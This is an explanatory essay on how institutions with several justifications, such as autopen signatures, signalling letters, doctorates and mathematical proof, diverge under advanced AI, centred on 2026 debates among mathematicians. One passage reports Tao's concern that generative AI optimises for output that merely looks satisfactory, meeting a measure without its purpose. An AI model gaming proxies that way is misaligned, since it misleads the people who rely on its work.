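# Institutions whose several justifications come apart under advanced AI

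## How one institution can rest on several reasons, and how technology separates them

Most long-lived institutions serve more than one purpose. Copyright encourages people to write new books and rewards those who have written them. A university course teaches students and gives employers evidence of what they learned. Paid work, elections and peer review (the practice by which researchers judge one another's papers before publication) also serve several purposes. For a long time nobody had to rank these purposes, because the same human work served all of them. Advanced AI can now do much of that work, and an institution that hands it over may keep serving one purpose while failing at another. People then have to decide which purpose they care about.

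The problem is older than AI, and a fairly silly machine is the easiest place to see it.

### The autopen

An autopen is a mechanical arm that holds an ordinary pen and traces a person's signature from a template. Politicians and celebrities use it to sign large numbers of letters, books and baseballs, and usually don't disclose it. *A Fountain Pen Come to Life* (Moradi and Levy, 2024) cites one manufacturer's estimate of about 500 machines in Washington in 1983.

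In 2022 the publisher Simon & Schuster offered 900 "hand-signed" copies of Bob Dylan's book *The Philosophy of Modern Song* for $599 each, as Morris (2022) reported in *Fortune*. Each copy came with a letter in which the publisher's chief executive said that Dylan had signed it by hand. Buyers compared photographs online and found that the signatures were nearly identical. Simon & Schuster at first insisted that they were authentic, then apologised and offered refunds. Dylan also apologised, and explained that vertigo and the pandemic had made signing sessions difficult. The signatures were in real ink and had the shape of Dylan's own, and were probably neater than he would have managed at a signing table, but he had not written them by hand.

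A stranger case had come up in May 2011, when Congress extended the Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law of 2001, minutes before parts of it were due to lapse. President Obama was in France. According to Truthout, a White House staff member was ready to fly there with the bill, but Congress took too long. Aides woke Obama at 5:45 a.m., when it was 11:45 p.m. in Washington. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2011) that Obama reviewed and approved the bill and directed an aide in writing to have the autopen sign it. Officials believed no president had signed a law that way before. A former aide to George W. Bush told Fox News that Bush's staff had avoided signing laws by autopen in case a judge threw them out.

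The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill "he shall sign it". Obama's lawyers relied on *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the president on such questions. The opinion separates two acts that signing by hand combines: deciding to approve a bill, which only the president can do, and putting the president's name on the paper, which a subordinate or a machine can do on the president's instruction. It relies mainly on old commercial law. In 1701 an English chief justice held that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, and that it was then "the same as if he had done it himself".

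Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, was not persuaded. Graves (2011) and 20 other members of Congress asked Obama to sign the bill again in person and give up the practice. Graves also told The Washington Times that Obama should have left France early and shown the American people "the proper level of respect", a complaint that was not really about validity.

The argument came back in December 2025, when President Trump declared that everything Joe Biden's administration had signed by autopen, including pardons, was void. Legal scholars told Jacobson (2025), in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons*, that the Constitution does not require a president to sign a pardon personally, and Biden maintained that he had made every decision himself. The dispute was different from the one in 2011 because Trump's allies now suspected that aides had made the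 decisions. A handwritten signature would have been some evidence that Biden had made them, and an autopen signature is much weaker evidence, even where the law accepts it. A source in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* said that prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation because they could find no legal basis for it, but officials in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026) said that it was still active.

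### What the human work was for

Dylan's buyers and Graves cared about whether a person had signed by hand, even though the mark was the same. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) separate three kinds of reason why this might matter. They write about text but expect the same pattern with images, music and physical objects.

Human work has an *evidentiary function* when it is a clue to something hidden about the person who did it. When a student sends a professor an email carefully tailored to the professor's research, the professor can infer from the time it took that the student's interest is genuine. A school essay is evidence of what the pupil knows.

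An institution has a *formative function* when doing its work changes the person who does it. Teachers set essays partly because students come to understand an argument by formulating and revising it. Requiring judges to write out their reasons is meant to make them deliberate more carefully than they would if they only announced a result.

The *constitutive function* is harder to define. Here the work of making something is part of what it is, so two otherwise identical objects with different histories are different things. Whether some words amount to a promise depends on who says them and in what circumstances, a point Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour take from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A will or a statute is valid only if people produced it by the proper procedure, whatever its wording. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also draw on the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who analyses an achievement as a difficult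 process together with its product. On her view, if two books are equally good, the one that was harder to write is the greater achievement.

All of these conflict with what Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call an output-oriented account, which holds that a practice is worth as much as its product. On this view, nobody loses anything if a machine makes an equally good product.

An episode that Moradi and Levy describe can illustrate each of these positions. In 2004 the press revealed that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, had used an autopen to sign condolence letters to the families of soldiers killed in Iraq. Rumsfeld defended the practice by its output, saying that the machine got the letters to grieving families sooner. A retired colonel worried about the effect on the signer, asking how officials could feel the impact of a death if they were not even looking at the letters. A family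 might take a handwritten name as evidence that the secretary had given their loss a few minutes of his time. Or they might feel, without inferring anything, that a machine cannot offer condolence.

Those last two reactions are easy to confuse, and scholars do not always classify them the same way. Moradi and Levy describe an autograph as evidence of an exchange between the star and the fan, while Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use Dylan's signature as an example of the constitutive function. Suppose Dylan had filmed himself holding each of the 900 copies while the machine signed it. The film would be better proof that he had handled the book than any signature could be, so a buyer who still felt cheated must have wanted something other than proof.

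Constitutive claims are easy to make and hard to refute, so people could use them to defend almost any old habit. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that whoever claims the loss has to explain why the displaced activity is still essential once there is an alternative. They don't treat every kind of help as suspect. They borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Suits, in which a mountaineer who uses ropes has still climbed the mountain but someone who reaches the top by helicopter has not. Whether a chatbot is more like the rope or the helicopter presumably depends on what people do with it and what they think the activity is for.

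These losses affect different people and become noticeable at different times. Teachers, employers and editors notice the evidentiary loss almost immediately, because they still have to make decisions but can no longer draw the same conclusions from what they read. Honest writers are also affected, because once AI is available, readers have reason to discount everyone's text, even text written without AI. The formative loss falls on the people who would have done the work, especially novices. It may take years to show, when a profession's members are worse at spotting mistakes than their teachers were.

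Constitutive losses vary more. The recipient of an apology or an autograph may feel nothing until they learn how it was produced. In other cases, someone loses a role. Suppose a language model could predict exactly what a citizen would have written to a government agency about a proposed rule. The agency would have the comment it needed, but the citizen would have taken no part in making the rule.

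### First-order decoupling, and what a cheap signal costs

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the term *first-order decoupling* for the basic case, in which people become able to make a product without the human work that used to produce it, so the product loses its connection to whatever that work evidenced, formed or constituted. For example, the autopen decoupled signatures from the act of signing by hand.

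By late 2026 AI does this to nearly every kind of text that institutions depend on. Models write student essays, cover letters, referee reports, legal drafts and working computer code, often well enough that a reader cannot tell who or what wrote them. Hospitals use AI scribes to write up doctors' notes. AI finds proofs for problems that had been open for decades. In September 2026 mathematicians were arguing about what it meant for their profession that AI had generated a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of the field's most famous questions.

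*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) sets out a simple economic model of the evidentiary function. An employer wants able workers but cannot see who is able. Applicants can do something visible, such as earning a qualification or writing an impressive letter. Such an act is a *costly signal* of a trait if it takes more time, effort or money for people who lack the trait than for people who have it.

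Suppose employers take a good letter as a sign of ability, and the resulting reward is worth 2 units of effort to any applicant. Writing the letter takes an able applicant 1 unit of effort and a less able applicant 3. The able applicant gains 2 − 1 = 1 by writing, and so writes. The less able applicant would end up with 2 − 3 = −1, and so doesn't. Employers therefore receive letters only from able people, and their belief about letters is correct. This holds even if the letter has no other use, as long as the reward is worth more than the able applicant's effort and less than the less able applicant's.

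If AI reduces the effort of writing a letter to 0.2 for able applicants and 0.3 for less able ones, both gain from writing, by 1.8 and 1.7. Both therefore write, and employers can no longer tell from a letter whether its sender is able. The reward will soon fall below 2. If half the applicants are able and employers pay only for the average ability they expect, it falls to 1. Able applicants then net 0.8, down from 1, and less able applicants net 0.7, up from 0. Everyone keeps writing as long as employers assume that anyone who sends no letter is less able.

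Employers could respond by asking for more letters. If seven letters take seven times as much effort as one, the able applicant needs 1.4 units of effort and the less able applicant 2.1, so a reward of 2 is again worth the effort only for the able applicant. But the able applicant now needs 1.4 units to prove what used to take 1. AI has made writing easier for everybody, but the less able applicant now needs only one and a half times as much effort as the able one, down from three times. The smaller that ratio is, the more effort able applicants need to stand out.

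The model treats the hours students spend writing as a burden justified only by what the writing reveals, a limitation that matters particularly for schools. If the work also has a formative function, some of those hours are themselves a benefit. A teacher who finds a quicker way to discover what students know then solves the evidentiary problem completely, but does not replace what students gained from doing the writing.

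### When purposes stop lining up

The purposes that one practice used to serve together can then diverge, and people who relied on the practice for different reasons find that they want different things from it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour reserve the term *second-order decoupling* for this change.

One example comes from administrative law. American courts require federal agencies to give detailed reasons for new regulations, a doctrine known as "hard look" review. One justification is that drafting the reasons makes officials deliberate. Another is that a thorough record takes so much work that an agency willing to produce one must really value the policy. While officials had to write the record themselves, a judge could require it without choosing between these justifications. Once an AI model can draft it in an afternoon, the record no longer guarantees deliberation or demonstrates commitment,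 and the two justifications lead to different remedies. A judge who cares about deliberation would want officials to do the drafting themselves, while one who cares about commitment could accept evidence that the agency has given up something else for the regulation, such as political capital.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour compare such a text to a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for a thing that several groups use for their own ends without agreeing on what it is for. (Sociologists of organisations also have a meaning of their own for "decoupling". They apply it to formal rules that drift away from what people actually do, as when a company has a complaints procedure on paper and its managers settle everything in the corridor. In the cases here everybody may follow the rules to the letter, and the rules have stopped achieving something they used to achieve.)

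As long as an institution's purposes coincide, people can reasonably save effort by measuring or rewarding one thing and trusting the rest to come with it. What they measure is a *proxy*, and how far they can trust it depends on how closely it correlates with what they want.

A little statistics makes this exact. Take two qualities, say the polish of a student's essay and the student's grasp of the subject. Put both on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of students fall between −1 and 1. Assume that the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that a straight line describes how one goes with the other. Then the expected grasp of a student whose essay scores *x* is the correlation times *x*:

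E[grasp | polish = *x*] = ρ*x*

With a correlation of 0.8, a student whose essay scores 2 has an expected grasp of 1.6. The standard deviation around that prediction is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so about 4 in 1,000 such students have a below-average understanding. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected grasp for the same score is only 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so about one in three such students has a below-average understanding.

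Even with the good proxy, a teacher who picks out essays at 2 gets understanding at 1.6, although nobody has cheated or changed their behaviour. The drop from 0.8 to 0.2 has a different cause: students have found a way to improve polish alone. AI harms the ranking because it improves essays by different amounts, depending on who uses it and how heavily, and that may have little to do with who understands the subject. If it improved every essay equally, the ranking would stay the same.

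In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. People now usually quote a shorter version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that the goals of mathematics used to be proxies for one another but are now diverging.

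### Agreement without a shared reason

People may have had good reason not to settle beforehand what degrees or signatures were for. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued that legal systems work as well as they do partly because the people in them agree on a result and a narrow, low-level reason for it, and leave open the deeper question of why it is right.

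Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observes that people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think that humans have obligations to nature itself, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies, as when everyone accepts that murder is wrong and they divide over abortion. Sunstein is mainly interested in people who agree on particulars while their theories differ.

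His most instructive case is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, but the members could not agree on a ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to differences in crime. So the members gave up on theory and started from the average sentences judges had been giving. Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission, later said that it "couldn't" rationalise the whole system because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions.

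Sunstein thinks this approach has several advantages. People with limited time can manage it. It lets them live together without attacking one another's deepest convictions, and it leaves room for views to change. Those who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because no court has declared their whole outlook mistaken. He also acknowledges the risk that people can agree on something unjust. The commission, for example, may have carried old ignorance or prejudice forward by averaging past sentences.

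Agreements of the kind Sunstein described last while their supporters' different reasons support the same policy. Technology, which he was not writing about, can change that. Suppose a law protects a rare frog, and a laboratory becomes able to extract and store every useful compound from it. People who wanted to save the frog for medicine would no longer have a reason to do so. Those who worried about the ecosystem would still need live frogs in the pond, and those who believed in a duty to the species would consider the extraction irrelevant. The law's wording would be the same, but its supporters would no longer agree on whether to protect the frog.

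### Choices that the rule-makers never faced

The people in Sunstein's examples could say where they disagree if pressed. Lawrence Lessig, another American legal scholar, was interested in rules whose makers had never had reason to disagree, or even to decide what they thought. In *Code version 2.0*, a book about law and the internet, Lessig (2006) illustrates this with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

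In Lessig's story, the FBI is looking for a classified document that is illegal to possess without clearance. It releases a worm that gets onto private computers and scans each hard disk for the document. If the worm finds it, it sends the FBI a message, and if not, it erases itself. The worm reports nothing else and does not slow the computer down, and the owner never knows it was there.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". It was aimed at the general warrants of the British crown, which let officers ransack homes without suspecting anyone in particular. The worm also searches everyone without suspicion, which the amendment seems to forbid, but it breaks down no doors, reads no private letters, and harms only people who have the forbidden document. Lessig compares it to the sniffer dogs that the law allows at airports,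 though the worm, unlike the dogs, goes unnoticed.

Whether the worm is constitutional depends on what the Fourth Amendment protects. The worm is illegal if the amendment protects people from any search without suspicion, but it may well be legal if the amendment protects them only from burdensome searches without suspicion. The framers' views can't settle the question, because every general search in 1791 burdened people, and the framers never had to say whether they objected to the burden or to the lack of suspicion. Lessig calls this a *latent ambiguity*: a rule was clear in its original setting, but applying it in a new one requires a choice between values, which its makers never had to make.

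Not every new technology has this effect. Lessig contrasts the worm with *Olmstead v. United States*, a 1928 case in which federal agents tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines without entering his property. Chief Justice Taft wrote for the majority that there had been no search because there had been no trespass. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that trespass had been the way to invade someone's privacy in 1791, and that a court had to cover wiretaps to preserve the old protection. Lessig illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a rule against trespass protected 90 percent of private life in 1791 but only 50 percent once people talked by telephone. Brandeis would widen the rule to restore the 90 percent. The Supreme Court adopted his view in 1967.

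Lessig admires Brandeis's method, which he calls translation. It works when there is a known value to carry into the new setting. He describes latent ambiguities as the cases in which "fidelity runs out".

The boundary is less clear than it sounds. The ban on trespass had protected both property and privacy, so Taft might have replied that Brandeis was choosing the one he preferred and calling it fidelity. Lawyers can also deny that there is any ambiguity, as the Office of Legal Counsel in effect did about the president's signature. On its view, if courts had for generations accepted a person's name written by someone else, then "sign" already had a settled meaning when the Constitution was written, and the autopen raised no new question. Anyone who sides with Graves has to explain why signing a law is different from signing a commercial bill.

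Sunstein's situation and Lessig's call for different responses. In Sunstein's, people have set aside a disagreement they know about, so each side has a position and they can bargain over it. In Lessig's, the makers of a rule never chose between the values at stake, so studying their intentions more carefully will not help. Somebody now has to choose and defend the choice on its merits. Lessig finds the same difficulty in copyright's doctrine of fair use. He doubted that the United States had anyone to make such choices. He thought American judges did not feel entitled to pick the value that made the most sense, and he had too low an opinion of the rest of the government to expect it to choose well.

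## Mathematical research: finding proofs and understanding them

Mathematicians are now publicly trying to make a choice of the kind Lessig described. In 2026 AI began to solve some of their most famous open problems, and they found that they disagreed about why they had wanted the solutions.

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from agreed starting points, called axioms, by steps that leave no room for doubt. A statement with a proof is called a theorem. Mathematicians win jobs and prizes largely by proving new theorems, but they must want more than that. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) points out that a computer or a monkey could apply the rules of logic to the standard axioms forever without considering what any of it meant. All the resulting theorems would be correct, but hardly any would be worth reading.

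### Why a solved problem counted for so much

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, was about 11 when he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove it. He began with the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, and he hoped to show that no such difference is itself a cube. When that got him nowhere, he took the differences of those differences, 12, 18 and 24, and saw that they go up by 6 each time. He tried other powers and found that taking differences n times for nth powers always gives the constant n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 6 for cubes).

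None of this proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But when Gowers's teachers later taught difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, described famous problems as landmarks for measuring how well people understood the subject. One of them, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly needed a new idea, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually taught to students. A department that hired the solver also got someone who could probably train others, so it could count theorems without specifying whether it was paying for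 truth, insight or teaching.

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker quotes Tao as saying that pure mathematicians usually pose problems because trying to solve them tends to develop the field, rather than because they badly want the answers. On this view, a solution that arrives too early, with no explanation of how anyone reached it, can do more harm than good.

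The reward system had a flaw even before AI. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says that he never wrote down his best theorem. He had left academia to found a machine-learning company, and he announced the theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that some young mathematician would work out the details. He now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the theorem removed everyone else's incentive to write it up.

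### From a proof to a textbook

The fullest analysis of what mathematicians want is Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (18 August 2026), based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe or like it, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost, and to ask what the goals of mathematics are.

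He knows of no official list of mathematicians' goals, so he offers a partial one. Mathematicians try to solve pure and applied problems, develop theories and techniques, and understand the world. They also try to keep a community going, train young people who will later steer the subject, add to a shared body of knowledge, and make things of lasting beauty.

In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Someone solving a hard problem might invent a technique that other researchers developed, students learned, and people in other fields found uses for. Mathematicians could therefore treat one or two goals as proxies for the rest. Tao expects AI to weaken these links for two reasons. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. AI companies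 also gain from results they can advertise, and those are often the results that mathematicians used as proxies. The first reason is weaker when a computer checks every step of a proof, because a flawed proof can't pass by looking right, but it still applies to everything else a reader wants from a proof.

Tao then considers problem-solving alone and tries to state what mathematicians want from it. His first version of the goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This doesn't exclude false proofs, which strangers often send to mathematicians with public email addresses, so his second version also requires verifying the solutions. Computers increasingly do this using proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language.

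But a proof may be correct even if nobody understands it, including the person who prompted the AI. A website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number of them have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted proofs say they aren't qualified to check them.

So Tao's third version adds that other mathematicians must be able to understand the result. He finds that AI writes with nearly perfect grammar but often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new idea. He expects this to improve, but worries that a proof can also be too smooth. Human authors usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or a paragraph obviously redrafted several times, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean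 Bourgain with frustrated notes. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

The fourth version requires the mathematical community to digest the result and accept it. Authors can help by describing their false starts, but readers still have to digest the result themselves. The fifth also requires the result to enter the definitive theory of its field. Somebody restates it in its natural generality, replaces the first proof with the right one and connects it to neighbouring results, until students can learn it from a textbook. Tao calls this canonicalization and thinks it is the slowest and most valuable part of the process. AI depends on it too, because the models learned their mathematics from theories that people had tidied up this way.

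Tao now divides what had been one step into five: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up, getting the community to accept it and canonicalising it. Only finding proofs was ever an explicit goal. He predicts that if AI speeds that up and mathematicians change nothing else, a backlog will form at every later stage. Proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Correct, readable papers will overwhelm the volunteer referees, and published results will be too numerous to work into definitive form.

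Suppose a field produces 12 results a month and its experts can absorb 10. If AI raises production to 100, the backlog grows by 90 a month instead of 2. The experts may even absorb fewer than 10, since they also have to choose which results to read. Bessis's story also suggests that once AI has claimed a theorem, there may be little credit left for explaining it. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI summit in August, Litt (2026) imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He presented this as an outcome to avoid, not a prediction.

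Tao would give mathematicians less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and canonicalising. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Readers need not accept all of his revisions. Each one points out something that would otherwise be missing, and will persuade only readers who care about that thing. Someone who just wants to know whether a statement is true could stop at verification. Litt raises a practical worry about rewarding skills such as exposition on the grounds that AI is still weak at them, since models improve much faster than universities change their rules.

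### What AI had solved by the autumn of 2026

Tao complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from people who announce successes and leave out failures. He makes an exception for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research-level problems they have solved, with solutions that nobody has posted online. For its second batch, the project gave ten problems to four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Expert referees judged both correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees considered essentially flawless or needing only minor revision. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The total of seven combines the results of all four systems, so a mathematician who used just one might have got fewer good solutions, and would have had no referee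 to say which ones to trust.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It sorted them into 372 groups of results, which either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced roughly nine groups of results for every hundred problems.

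Tao's prediction applied immediately to the release. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) noted in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The company estimated that each result had taken about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed just one week to check and understand each group, the whole set would take about seven years.

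### The Riemann hypothesis: proof and explanation

By early December AI had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the recent results listed in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). The original hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. The generalised version extends the conjecture to a wider family of functions.

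Tao warned in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. A program such as Lean can help verify a proof, but mathematicians may still have to explain it.

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and that the proof ends in the stated theorem, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that produced it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

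For some purposes, it is enough to know that a result is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its answers were guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Once the hypothesis is proved, the guarantee holds, even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis is true.

Understanding the proof is a separate task. A number theorist who wants to learn why the zeros lie where they do, and whether the same idea works elsewhere, needs more than a certificate. The result is recent and canonicalization is slow, so it is too soon to say that people have failed to understand it.

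Braverman describes his colleagues as both fascinated and uneasy, though an advance of this size would normally just excite them. He objects to their habit of asking what will happen to mathematics, because it makes them spectators. He thinks they should ask what they want to happen instead.

### Two declarations and their critics

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the autumn's results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2 June 2026) grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. Its 16 drafters list several values. Proofs should give certainty and an understanding of why something is true. Named authors should take credit for results and answer for their correctness. Nobody should need proprietary equipment to follow an argument, and mathematicians should decide for themselves which questions matter. The drafters ask researchers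 to disclose their use of AI, keep credit and responsibility with humans, and publish in peer-reviewed venues rather than rely on press releases. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

People can sign all this without agreeing on which value comes first, much as Sunstein's environmentalists could support one law for different reasons. The 25 Fields medallists took a harder line in their declaration of 11 September. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that it came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. Baker wrote that the solution felt like a loss when it should have felt like a triumph. One reason was that much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who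 had contributed key ideas. Another was that OpenAI had spent, by his estimate, millions of dollars of computing on models that nobody outside the company could use.

The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They argue that the mass production of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop. Companies announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new methods or cite the people whose work they used. Unless mathematicians are willing to develop the ideas afterwards, knowledge will no longer pass from one generation to the next. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

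Gowers agreed with much of it but didn't sign, mainly because he rejects the ranking. Some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others the reverse is true. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He has reason to feel the conflict, because his group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by working out how humans do it. The group lost one of its main motivations when language models learned to prove theorems without that insight.

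His objection describes mathematicians fairly, but it is less reassuring than it might seem, because wanting to solve a problem is different from wanting someone to have solved it. AI can disappoint people at both ends of Gowers's spectrum, and the people it satisfies are those who wanted the answer for some further use. Baker suspects that what many mathematicians really value is the feeling of illumination when they prove something, and the company of others who care about it. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that she reads papers partly to marvel at the human brains behind them. She also would not buy an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band. Her loss is constitutive, because human authorship is part of what she values, and a better-written proof would not make up for it.

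Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by an online forum for mathematicians. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding have always changed, as mathematicians moved from geometric construction to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a sort of periodic table of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Researchers already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and with machine-verified theorems they would do so more. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, but nobody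 regrets losing it now that we have satellites.

The comparison with longitude works only if sailors and mathematicians want the same sort of thing. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and satellites now provide that information. The classification of finite simple groups is a better example for Nguyen, but many people each understood part of that proof. It is possible that nobody understands any part of an AI proof. Nguyen would presumably say that a group of mathematicians can study it afterwards, and he does say that this will make them decide what is worth understanding.

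In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a complaint that is harder for the medallists to answer. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding papers, with committees counting publications and citations. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for becoming efficient at producing it.

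Others have been more welcoming. In *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2024), Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, had already set out ways computer-checked mathematics could help his colleagues. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits he fears for his job but says mathematicians should not confuse this fear with the aims of their subject. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and sees no case for keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

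### The people in training

Students have more to lose than professors. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that doctoral students hear from social media, their peers and even famous professors that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they can. He disagrees with this advice. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda, he argues that people will keep earning a living from mathematics.

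Baker understands why students and researchers without tenure are frightened, because the future of the profession is so uncertain. He points out that most universities employ many mathematicians primarily because undergraduates take mathematics classes, and he hopes this will continue. He expects good teaching and exposition to matter more than before, and doubts that research ability alone will be enough.

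### A doctorate for understanding

Litt thinks universities most urgently need to change how they train students. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) summarises his proposal in *OpenAI横扫100多道世界难题，他却说：数学才刚开始*. A doctoral thesis has served both to contribute new mathematics and to show other people that the student has mastered the subject. AI undermines the second purpose, because a student could now submit a thesis containing real new results without having read all of it.

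Litt would separate the two by awarding doctorates to people who have become genuine experts on a deep and important question and can pass that understanding on. Students could still write a thesis, but the degree would depend much more on a demanding oral defence. Candidates would have to explain the problem, answer the examiners' persistent follow-up questions, work through unfamiliar examples and adapt a method to a new situation. It would matter much less whether AI had found the result first.

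The written thesis is already losing value as evidence that a student understands the work. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly every American doctoral dissertation in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found AI-generated writing in 29 per cent of those filed in 2026 and in none before 2023. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year, though students already heading for industry may have cared less about the writing. AI writing doesn't prove ignorance, since students from non-English-speaking countries used it more and some of them may have understood their work perfectly well. An examiner could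 probably find out whether a student understands the work by questioning them at a blackboard for two hours, but a reader can't tell from the thesis alone.

Under Litt's proposal, the doctorate would therefore still be evidence about the candidate, and in one respect better evidence, since a long conversation is much harder to fake than a document. But a university on another continent can read a thesis, while it would have to take the examiners' word for a defence. Those examiners are also the experts whose time is already short in Tao's pipeline. And while an original theorem used to be evidence that its author could find something new, often after years of being stuck, a defence is mainly evidence that the candidate understands what someone or something has found.

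The effect on the formative function is harder to predict. Students would have to learn the mathematics to answer the questions, which a thesis does not now guarantee. But Gowers understood difference sequences as well as he did because he had discovered them, and a student who begins with AI's proof may not understand it as well. Tao wants tight limits on AI in students' training for much the same reason. His proposal and Litt's are compatible. Gowers learned from a case that Euler had already settled, so a supervisor could set a solved problem and ask the student not to look at the answer. It is unclear whether anyone will spend two years on a problem under those conditions.

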